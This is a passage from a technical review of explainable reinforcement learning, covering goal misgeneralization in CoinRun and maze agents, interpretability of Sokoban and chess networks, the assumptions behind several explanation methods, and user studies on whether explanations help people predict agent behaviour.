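The explanation "it seeks the coin" would pass any prediction test on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. Testing on new levels is usually a stronger check, but it would not help here because the generator puts the coin at the end of those too.

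Variety doesn't help if it is in the wrong part of the environment. The agent still ignored the coin after training on a hundred thousand different layouts, whereas placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on location until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

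### Other evidence on variety

An earlier paper, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), suggests that variety can also make a network harder to interpret. It compares agents trained with and without random changes to the appearance of their environment, which engineers use to prepare simulated robots for the real world. The randomised agents developed more robust but more entangled representations, and relied more on memory of earlier steps. Entangled representations are usually harder to label one by one, so this is some evidence against a simple reading of the "if" part of the hypothesis. The effects depended heavily on the task and on whether the agent could sense its own joints.

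Procedural generation also helps researchers tell whether a network groups situations by meaning or by appearance. In Atari games with fixed scenes, situations that mean the same thing usually also look the same, so a group could reflect either. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, therefore used four procedurally generated games, including CoinRun, and found groups of situations that looked different but had similar meanings. Fifteen people watched clips from three of the games and mostly agreed that the groups made sense, though less so for FruitBot. But Zhang and colleagues had added a component to the network that encourages tighter groups, so an ordinary agent's groups might be less distinct.

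Neither of these studies repeats the test of the diversity hypothesis, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from one game and two raters. Repeating the test would require training otherwise identical agents on different amounts of variety and having people rate the features without knowing which agent each came from.

### Inside agents that play mazes, Sokoban and chess

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside one of the maze agents that had learned to go to the top right corner. The agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, depending partly on how close the cheese was. Using three distances, they could predict with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing that it would. Neither "it seeks cheese" nor "it seeks the corner"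 is a complete explanation of its behaviour, even in a world that contains little except walls and cheese.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' activity with their activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at a key junction in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing these channels, so other mechanisms must also be involved. The behavioural findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks.

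The most detailed work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict which way the agent would later enter each square and push each box. To test whether the agent uses this information, they built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activity to favour the long one. Edits to the final layer sent the agent the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Comparable random edits succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

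In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) needed a more precise version of the same type of edit to see effects in difficult standard levels. Even when they counted a change to any alternative direction as a success, their edits worked for 82.5 per cent of box movements but only 20.7 per cent of agent movements. Comparing 20.7 per cent with the 98.8 per cent from Bush and colleagues exaggerates the difference, because Bush and colleagues counted whole levels solved by the chosen route, while this study counted single actions. Many of those actions were also pushes, during which the plan for the agent's own path has no effect. Still, someone who had seen only the results from the handcrafted levels would have expected the original edit to work more widely than it did.

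Some of the findings carried over to other networks. A smaller network with memory also represented a plan, improved it when given extra time, and sometimes walked in circles to gain that time. A network without memory represented a plan too, but could not improve it from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but leave open whether the finding generalizes to other agents and environments.

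Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of how the plan forms. Particular channels store the direction of future moves, and the network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, retreating when it meets an obstacle. The researchers analysed one network in detail and found the same pattern in four others. They also used their account to predict an effect outside training. When they strengthened the connections that extend paths, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Solving one large level doesn't show how often this works, but the researchers would have been unlikely to find the right change if their account were inaccurate.

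Chess is a much harder game, and the network studied is larger. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) shows that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, considers future moves in certain positions. A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), found that learned habits can override look-ahead in a chess network. "It looked ahead" may therefore be the wrong explanation for a move even if the network has a look-ahead mechanism.

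According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of network internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. These successes may provide little evidence about agents in less orderly settings.

### Which way simplicity biases a test

A simple environment can make an explanation method look too good or too bad, depending on what the environment lacks. If two cues always occur together, the test is too easy, because an explanation that names the wrong cue still passes. This affects any method that researchers judge by its predictions on ordinary levels, including surrogate policies and written explanations. Handcrafted levels can also make a method look too good if they leave out situations where it would fail.

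Testing in a simple environment can also make an explanation method look worse than it is. If there are so few levels that the agent memorises them, a method that looks for recognisable objects may find none, even though it would work on an agent trained with more variety. Plain visuals can have a similar effect, as the failure of feature visualisation in CoinRun shows.

An environment can have few kinds of objects but still vary a lot. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed was trained on 900,000 levels, all built from walls, floors, boxes and targets. Such environments are probably the best places to test faithfulness, if the researcher also varies the cues that might be confused with each other. For the robot and its yellow tape, a plain grid with tape on only some of the staircases would be a better test than a realistic warehouse with tape on all of them.

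## What each kind of explanation method assumes about its environment

An explanation method can break down in a larger environment because it takes too long to run, or because the environment lacks something the method needs. Faster computers can fix only the first problem. A method that needs named features still won't work on raw pixels, and a method that divides the reward into parts still won't work when the reward has only one.

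### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each of the agent's inputs a share of the credit for an action. Saliency maps do this for images. Many other methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The steps for one input are:

1. Choose a group of the other inputs and treat the rest as unknown.
2. Find how likely the action is given only that group, by averaging over the states the agent visits that share those values.
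3. Add the input in question to the group and find the probability again.
4. Record the change, repeat for every possible group, and take a weighted average.

With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*)]

Here *C* is a group of inputs that excludes *i*, |*C*| is its size, and *v*(*C*) is the probability of the action given only that group. The weights make every order of adding the inputs count equally.

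Suppose the robot has two inputs, whether it sees stairs and whether it sees yellow tape, and its network responds only to the tape. It goes up in 40 per cent of all the states it visits, and every time it sees tape. All the staircases have tape, so knowing about the stairs is as informative as knowing about the tape. The probability is therefore 0.4 with both inputs unknown and 1 otherwise. The tape's share of the credit is:

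½ × (1 − 0.4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.3

The stairs also get 0.3, although the network does not use them. The calculation is exact, so more computing would not correct the error. Blanking out one input at a time would show that only the tape matters, but it would also put the network in situations it has never encountered.

Exact Shapley values need the probability for every possible group of inputs, and each added input doubles the number of groups:

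| Environment | Inputs | Groups (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 256 |
| Dunk City Dynasty (basketball) | 520 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵⁶ |

At a billion groups a second, computing a single exact explanation in the basketball game would take about 10¹⁴⁰ years, so researchers approximate. The simplest method samples some of the groups at random, but the sampling must start over for every state and whenever the agent changes.

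Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks. The first estimates the probability of an action given any group of inputs, and the second uses those estimates to learn all the inputs' contributions to that probability at once. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the second network. They checked the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, so a typical error was less than 0.1. Errors in the first network made the second less accurate.

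Beechey and Şimşek also trained the networks on versions of the game with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. The amount of training needed hardly grew with the size of the game, so the method is practical at that size. But nobody could calculate exact values to check the results against, and they point out that the training error does not measure accuracy. The evidence that the method's answers are right therefore comes from smaller games.

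Another shortcut is to explain a simpler model instead of the agent. TabularSHAP, the method from *XRL-Bench*, does this with decision trees, whose structure makes Shapley values fast to calculate. In Dunk City it took 0.003 seconds per explanation, compared with about 10 seconds for two other methods.

The resulting values describe the trees, which may not match the agent. If the trees respond to stairs and the network responds to tape, the method will credit the stairs, even though the trees and the network choose the same action in every recorded state. The risk is probably greater in a large environment. The Dunk City dataset has 18,889 recorded decisions for 52 possible actions, or about 360 per action, while the much simpler Lunar Lander has about 55,000 per action. The fidelity tests described earlier provide some indirect evidence that the trees match the agent, because they change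 the agent's own inputs, but the results in Dunk City were mixed, with TabularSHAP first on one measure and fourth on another. A direct check would compare the trees' choices with the agent's in new games, especially unusual ones.

### Surrogate decision trees

A tree fitted to an agent's recorded runs has a weakness when it plays by itself. One mistake can take it to a state that the agent never reached, where it has no example to follow. VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

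1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Find out what the agent would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
4. Resample the records so that states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
5. Fit a new tree, repeat from step 2, and keep the tree that performs best.

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the algorithm to several agents, gives the weight for step 4 as the value of the state minus the value of the worst action there:

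*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

For the robot, this weight is 5 − 4 = 1 in the corner and 6 − (−21) = 27 beside the stairs, so the tree uses its branches mainly to avoid falls. Some agents learn action probabilities without learning a value for each action. For one of these, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores. This gap measures how strongly the network favors one action rather than how bad a mistake would be, and it can be large even where a mistake would matter little.

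VIPER assumes that a small tree can imitate the agent. This was true in a toy version of Pong, where Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes from a network of 600 neurons. The tree was small enough for software to check every possible game in under five seconds. The check showed that the tree could miss a ball that started on the right, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed this. Trees also performed as well as the original networks in cart-pole and in a variant of Atari Pong, but the Atari agent received a list of named quantities instead of the screen.

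Even a simple rule can require a large decision tree. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number. To represent "move left if the ball is to the left of the paddle" on a screen 80 columns wide, it needs at least 80 end points, because each position of the paddle requires its own comparison. If the designer adds the ball's column minus the paddle's column as an input, one comparison is enough. The size of the tree therefore depends on the designer's choice of inputs as well as on how complicated the behaviour is.

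In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 end points scored 488 in cart-pole, close to their network's 500. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports better results for HalfCheetah. Some fairly simple policies could solve it and a 20-input version of Pong, but none could solve the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

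A tree can also behave differently from its network while achieving much the same result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a network that holds a pole steady with smoothly varying force. The network's tree has only a few force levels, so it switches between them and the pole keeps swinging slightly. An engineer who read the tree to find out why the network wears out its motor could be misled.

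More training data doesn't help if the tree is too small to represent the agent's policy. *SPOT* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of imitation, and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree can waste its few branches copying details of a complex policy. Both papers discuss building a good small tree directly for the task. That may produce a better controller, but the tree is then a new agent and doesn't explain the original one.

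### ReShap: more inputs and more actions

ReShap combines attribution with surrogate policies. In image games it first condenses the screen into 16 features, as described earlier. This reduces the number of groups for exact Shapley values from a figure with 8,497 digits to 65,536. The method then has three steps:

1. Run the agent for 1,000 episodes and record the features and the chosen action at each moment.
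2. Calculate each feature's Shapley value for those decisions.
3. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to all the records.

The Shapley values help describe the surrogates but are not used to fit them. Qian and colleagues tested the surrogates in two Atari games and Lunar Lander. The table shows each surrogate's score as a percentage of its agent's score, for agents trained with the PPO and DQN algorithms.

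| Agent and surrogate | Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) | Road Runner (18 actions) | Lunar Lander (4 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, decision tree | About 100 | 102.7 | 81.8 |
| PPO, logistic regression | 74.1 | 107.0 | 99.1 |
| PPO, linear regression | 64.3 | About 0 | −258.1 |
| DQN, decision tree | About 100 | 98.9 | 45.6 |
| DQN, logistic regression | 87.1 | 90.5 | 198.4 |
| DQN, linear regression | 41.9 | About 0 | −1,471.0 |

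Linear regression fails because it treats the actions as points on a scale. In one Ms. Pac-Man state it produces 6.76, which ReShap rounds to action 7. With two actions, as in cart-pole, the regression draws a line between them, but with 18 the numbering is arbitrary, and an action numbered halfway between two suitable ones may be terrible.

The trees imitated the agents better in the Atari games than in Lunar Lander, although Lunar Lander has half as many inputs, all of them named. The number of inputs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a tree will imitate an agent.

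These scores come from the full trees, but Qian and colleagues print versions cut down to three levels. The results show that a tree using 16 features can play Ms. Pac-Man almost as well as the agent, but they do not show whether a tree that a person could read would do so. The features come from a neural network, which the tree does not explain.

### Policy summaries

HIGHLIGHTS selects the moments with the largest gap between the values of the best and worst available actions. This gap equals VIPER's weight when the agent takes its best action. HIGHLIGHTS therefore also needs action values, and it assumes that a few high-stakes moments can represent the agent's behaviour. This is reasonable on the robot's grid, because the only large gaps are near the stairs and the robot's behaviour in the other cells is mostly predictable.

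On a motorway, a car can always swerve into the barrier, so the gap in estimated value between its best and worst actions is large at every moment. Small errors in those estimates could then decide which clips the viewer sees. If a robot passes the same staircase 50 times, the clips with the ten largest gaps may also be nearly identical. A designer can require the clips to differ, but then has to decide which differences matter.

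Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, argue that showing critical moments works less well when many units act at once, because viewers easily lose focus, but they do not measure this effect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* describes an alternative that groups similar states into landmarks and uses these to summarise the policy. A map of landmarks can cover more behaviour than a set of clips, but it depends on grouping states that the agent treats alike.

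### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual method finds its changed state as follows:

1. Choose an alternative action, such as going right instead of up.
2. Change the state and feed the result to the network.
3. Keep the changed states that lead to the alternative action.
4. Show the one closest to the original.

Software can try every possible change when there are only a few named inputs. If each input has ten possible values, there are 2,340 ways to change one or two of Lunar Lander's 8 inputs, and about 10.9 million ways to change one or two of Dunk City's 520. A computer can run a small network that many times. Images have too many possible changes to try one by one, so researchers train a second network to generate candidates.

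The method assumes that the changed state is plausible and that the agent could reach it. Boarding over a staircase on a grid meets this assumption. But two of Lunar Lander's inputs record whether each leg is touching the ground. Switching one of them on is a small change when measured by the number of inputs changed, but it can describe a lander high above the surface with one leg on the ground. The network would respond to that state as shown, but an engineer would learn nothing from the explanation about any landing that could happen.

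A state can also be plausible but unreachable. For example, an explanation might be that a treatment system would have chosen another drug if the patient were ten years younger. Such a patient is plausible, but a doctor can't make the patient younger. In a simulator, a researcher can search for a sequence of events that leads from a normal starting point to the changed state. Without a simulator, someone has to write down which changes are possible.

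Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on learned agents, so there is less evidence about how they scale than about how attribution methods or trees scale.

### Reward decomposition

In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate value for each named part of the reward, as in the earlier comparison of the robot's two routes. Because the agent chooses the action with the highest total value, these separate values determine what it does even if they are wrong estimates of future reward.

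This method assumes that the reward has parts a person can name. Lunar Lander meets this assumption, since its rewards and penalties cover approaching the pad, touching the ground, using fuel and crashing. Cart-pole is simpler but does not meet it, because its only reward is a point for each moment the pole stays up. The same problem arises in chess if the agent is rewarded only for winning. Each move would then have a single value, and the explanation would show only that the chosen move has the best chance of winning.

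The reward for a real task may have too many parts. A delivery company might base a robot's reward on speed, battery use, noise, wear and dozens of other things, some of which overlap. Belouadah and colleagues say that designing or splitting rewards is often impractical in complex environments. According to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), earlier research found that numerical rewards and costs overwhelm people when the policy and environment are complex.

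Another difficulty is that a company's finished agent has not learned a separate value for each part of the reward. Engineers can train a predictor for each part afterwards, but these predictors, like TabularSHAP's trees, are new models that may differ from whatever determines the agent's actions.

### Hand-drawn causal models

A causal model shows which things in the environment affect which others. In a method that Madumal and colleagues published in 2020, an expert supplies the structure:

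1. The expert lists the important variables, draws arrows from causes to effects, and labels the arrows with the agent's actions.
2. Software uses recorded runs to estimate the strength of each effect.
3. To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from that action towards the reward.

The method assumes somebody knows the variables and how they are connected. For the robot, an expert might draw arrows from "go right" to "near the stairs", from there to "fall", and from "fall" to the reward. But Zhang and colleagues point out that labelling arrows with actions is less informative in strategy games with many units. An arrow from the attacking units to the enemy's base would appear whenever those units attacked it, and a viewer could already see the attack by watching.

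Their own method, CausalXRL, learns the arrows from recorded games. For every pair of variables, it estimates how a change in one affects the other while holding the rest constant, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting models with two simpler surrogates by how often each predicted the agent's action:

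| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The tree was the best of the three in cart-pole, but its accuracy was 13.8 points lower in the small strategy game MicroRTS-Lite. CausalXRL's accuracy differed by 5.4 points between the two environments. Someone who tested only on cart-pole would have chosen the tree. The test included only states in which CausalXRL had found a cause for the agent's action, so its accuracy across all states may differ.

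CausalXRL doesn't need experts to draw the arrows in its causal graph, but it still relies on them to choose the variables. In the full MicroRTS game, each state is 6,912 numbers describing a 16 by 16 map. Experts replaced these with counts of each type of unit. The resulting graph can show that building more barracks leads to more soldiers, but it can't explain why the agent attacked from the left, because the counts don't include positions.

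Leaving out a variable can also create false arrows in the graph. For example, two kinds of unit may both become common late in a game, and a graph that omits time may show an arrow between them even though neither affects the other. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time as a variable to prevent such errors, but their method still assumes that the chosen variables include everything relevant. They describe the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning.

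### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn technical output into sentences that a non-specialist can read. Belouadah and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Run the agent and record a state and the action it took.
2. Use integrated gradients, the attribution method described earlier, to score each input.
3. Give the language model the state, the action, the scores, the agent's goal, the effects of each action and a list of common mistakes.
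4. Ask it to explain the action.

They also tried having the model criticise and rewrite its answer over four rounds, and training some models further on 500 checked examples per environment. People then graded explanations of 15 states in each environment for soundness, on a scale from 0 to 2. A sound explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the goal. The table shows the average grades.

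| Language model | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Lunar Lander, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.75 | 1.39 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Most of the models gave clearly worse explanations in Lunar Lander. But o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which produce a chain of reasoning before answering, did almost perfectly in both environments. Extra training also raised the smallest model's Lunar Lander grade from 0.48 to 1.90. All these models are now old, and better models probably no longer make most of these physics errors in small environments.

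The procedure still assumes that someone can describe the situation in words. Lunar Lander's state is a short list of named measurements, and a few lines of text cover the effects of its four actions. A camera image of a busy junction would be harder to describe, and the description might leave out the detail that mattered. Belouadah and colleagues did not test the procedure on tasks with images or several agents.

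In ReShap, Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain a decision tree's choice in Ms. Pac-Man. The inputs had no names, and the model answered that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This correctly describes the path through the tree but does not mention ghosts, pellets or walls.

A high fidelity grade in the comparison means the explanation mentions the inputs with the highest attribution scores. If the attribution is wrong about the agent, an explanation can repeat the error and still get the top grade. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a decision tree that imitates the agent, so its explanations depend on how closely the tree matches the agent.

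The soundness grade assumes that the agent's action serves its goal. Under the grading guide, an explanation that the agent pushes left to move away from the landing pad scores zero. If a faulty agent pushed left for that reason, the true explanation would score zero and an invented good reason could pass. This matters little for a well-trained lander, but engineers often want explanations because they suspect a fault.

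### Limits that more computing can and cannot remove

| Method | What more computing can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Cover more groups of inputs | Name the inputs, or separate cues that always occur together |
| Surrogate tree | Fit a larger tree to more runs | Make a tree with a thousand branches easy to read |
| Policy summary | Search more runs for important moments | Give the viewer time to watch more clips |
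| Counterfactual state | Try more changes | Tell which changes are possible without knowledge of the environment |
| Reward decomposition | Learn values for more parts | Find parts in a reward that has only one |
| Causal model | Test more pairs of variables | Include a variable that nobody recorded |
| Language model | Produce and check more drafts | Recover a reason that is missing from its information |

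Other kinds of work may overcome some of the limits in the right-hand column. A researcher can separate the stairs from the tape by removing the tape from some staircases. Qian and colleagues plan to use models that handle both images and text to give their 16 features meanings, although someone would then have to test each label against the agent. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly depends on well-defined predicates for larger problems, meaning statements about a state that are either true or false, such as "the robot is next to the stairs". A designer can write a complete set for a small grid in an afternoon, but choosing predicates for a hospital or a road may take longer than training the agent.

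## Whether explanations help people, from one task to another

Most developers of explanation methods don't test them on people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers in their 2022 survey (24 per cent) and in 16 of the 74 in the larger 2024 edition (22 per cent). Saulières found them in 55 of 238 papers (23 per cent). The surveys share many papers and count all years together, so they can't show whether user studies are becoming more common.

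A user study's findings are also limited to what the researchers asked participants. Milani and colleagues criticize some studies for checking whether people believe an explanation is useful without checking whether it is. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who do recruit participants commonly rely on such ratings, which may vary with the wording of the question and the mix of participants.

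Qian and colleagues evaluate ReShap with two very different tasks. In the first, participants receive an Atari game state and the surrogate policy, and work out by hand which action the policy would choose. In the second, they watch paired clips of the original agent and a surrogate, and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. A participant could follow a surrogate tree perfectly in the first task without knowing the agent's goal. A high trust rating in the second task is a good result only if the agent is trustworthy.

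### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues wanted a task with a known right answer that went beyond the next move. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- *Eat dots*: 1 point for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue and harmless.
- *Survive*: 0.5 points for each time step alive.
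- *Lose a life*: minus 0.5 points for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal because engineers who debug an agent often face behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

One hundred people, recruited online, each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Each question showed a game screen with an explanation and asked which of four goals the agent was pursuing. People who guessed would get 25 per cent right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three of the four questions for a given method right.

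| Method | What participants saw | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Action description | A sentence about the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
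| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

The results varied greatly with the agent's goal, although the game, the participants and the training algorithm stayed the same. With the video, people identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5 per cent. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunting one slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

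The reward summary worked well for only one goal. People were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but averaged about 30 per cent on the other three. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the chart was enough to identify it. Testing the method on that agent alone would have shown twice the accuracy of guessing.

The action description had a similar peak, at 46.5 per cent for the agent whose goal was to survive, but much of this came from participants' expectations. They chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of the cases in which it was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues explain that such a map can work only if the parts of the screen the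 network relies on for a given goal are also the parts people consider important.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated the action description almost as highly as the video, although they were 24 points less accurate with it, and they rated the reward summary lowest, although it came second in accuracy. A developer choosing by ratings would have picked the action description, a sentence that barely beat guessing, over the reward summary, a chart that revealed one of the goals.

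For the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31 per cent among "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent among "very confident" ones. For the action description, only 21 per cent of the "very confident" answers were correct, although there were just 48 of them. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues (both 2023), in which people also did badly despite feeling confident.

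The ranking of the four methods is less certain than the finding about ratings. The survey had only four questions per method and no attention checks once it was under way, and several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. No group saw the game screens without an explanation. The top-ranked method shows the agent playing, so part of its success may come simply from watching the agent. Three of the four methods, including the best two, came from Towers's own earlier work, which makes replication by other researchers more valuable.

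### One method in two games

Few researchers have tested the same explanation method on people in more than one environment. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests in a small grid and a much richer game.

Their method answers questions such as "why didn't you go up?" While the agent trains, a separate network, called an influence predictor, learns how strongly each source of reward bears on each action:

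*U*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) = |*r*<sub>c</sub>| + γ max *U*<sub>c</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r*<sub>c</sub> is the reward from source *c*, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is an action available there, and γ is the discount factor. The absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of influence, so the predictor for falls gives high values near a staircase. When a user proposes another action, the software simulates both routes, compares the influences along them, and fills in a sentence. In the researchers' example, a robot goes down around a wall although going up looks shorter. The explanation is that going up risks a fall down the stairs, so going down feels safer.

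The method resembles reward decomposition, but it uses separate models and leaves the agent unchanged. It also needs a way to simulate the route the agent did not take.

| | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| World | A room with a goal and coloured shapes, some dangerous | A two-dimensional version of Minecraft |
| Influence predictors | 2 | 15 |
| Participants | 81 in four groups | 96 in three groups |
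| What counts as correct | Both of two predictions | One prediction after an explanation |
| Correct with experiential explanations | 86% | 72% |
| Correct with the agent's values in numbers | 67% | 28% |
| Correct with a heatmap of values | 63% | Not tested |
| Correct with no explanation | 55% | 34% |

In MiniGrid, participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers made sure everyone guessed wrong in the first round by having the software set which shapes were dangerous after each guess. Participants then saw the right answer, with or without an explanation, and the researchers counted only the next two rounds. Participants given experiential explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation, but the differences from those given the heatmap or the numbers were not significant. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed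 a moderate difference.

In Crafter, the agent has to gather materials and build tools until it can dig up a diamond. The game resembles Minecraft, which many people know, so the researchers replaced its pictures with unrelated ones, such as ducks for zombies. Participants first predicted which of two options the agent would choose, and 34 of the 96 were right, fewer than would be expected from guessing. They then saw an experiential explanation, the agent's values or no explanation, and made a prediction about a new situation. The share of correct answers rose from 41 to 72 per cent in the group with experiential explanations and did not rise in the other two. That group was also better at ranking the factors that mattered to the agent, with an average squared error of 1.19, against 3.09 for people who saw values and 3.63 for people who saw no explanation.

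The advantage over no explanation therefore appeared in both games, where the explanations were also moderately faithful. Adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones picked the agent's action 72 per cent of the time in MiniGrid and 73 per cent in Crafter. In MiniGrid, agreement rose above 90 per cent where the influences were strongest. Averaged over nine runs in Crafter, the combined influences came within about 3 per cent of the agent's own value estimate. An agent's choice can depend on small differences in value between actions, so the combined influences can closely match its value estimate and still pick a different action.

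The method's general idea carried over from MiniGrid to Crafter, but its inventors had to redesign the explanation and adapt the game. In MiniGrid, the explanation averaged each influence over the whole route, while in Crafter, with 15 influences, it listed the strongest ones over the next few steps. The researchers made small edits to the Crafter sentences by hand and dropped the heatmap because the agent may cross the same spot several times for different reasons. They also kept the game's normally random map the same and added penalties for making weapons and killing creatures, because Crafter penalises only lost health.

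Explanations gave people a bigger advantage over those without one in Crafter than in MiniGrid, but this doesn't show that the method helps more in complex worlds. In MiniGrid, 70 to 75 per cent of the people without an explanation got each round right, since they could learn from what the agent had just done. In Crafter, the disguised pictures removed most other sources of knowledge. This makes Crafter a cleaner test of what the explanation conveys, but the result probably overstates the benefit to people who can recognise what the pictures show, such as a zombie.

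### Strategy games

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test, of explanations that follow the arrows in a causal model from an action towards the reward. In the test, 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II and then predicted what the agents would do. Those who received causal explanations predicted better than those who received simpler explanations or none. This is some evidence that explanations can help in a game with many units and long episodes, at least when an expert has drawn the causal model.

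*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports a more mixed result from a study with 124 people and a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for the separate parts of the expected reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood how the agent worked significantly better than the group that saw neither. But seeing both also took far more mental effort, and in some situations that group predicted the agent's next action worse than all the others.

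Other studies use prediction for different purposes or replace it. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people predicted an agent's next action, but only to make them think about its behaviour. The researchers were interested in the 240 explanations that the participants then wrote themselves, after learning about the agent from causal explanations, simpler ones or a plain description. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also uses Crafter, modified so that the agent collects ingredients and follows a recipe. Its 70 participants, 37 with explanations and 33 without, had to identify which features of the agent's surroundings had caused it to fail. Diagnosing a failure is closer to an engineer's work than predicting the next move. Someone could be good at one and poor at the other, so even two results from Crafter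 may not be comparable.

### From a volunteer's prediction to an operator's decision

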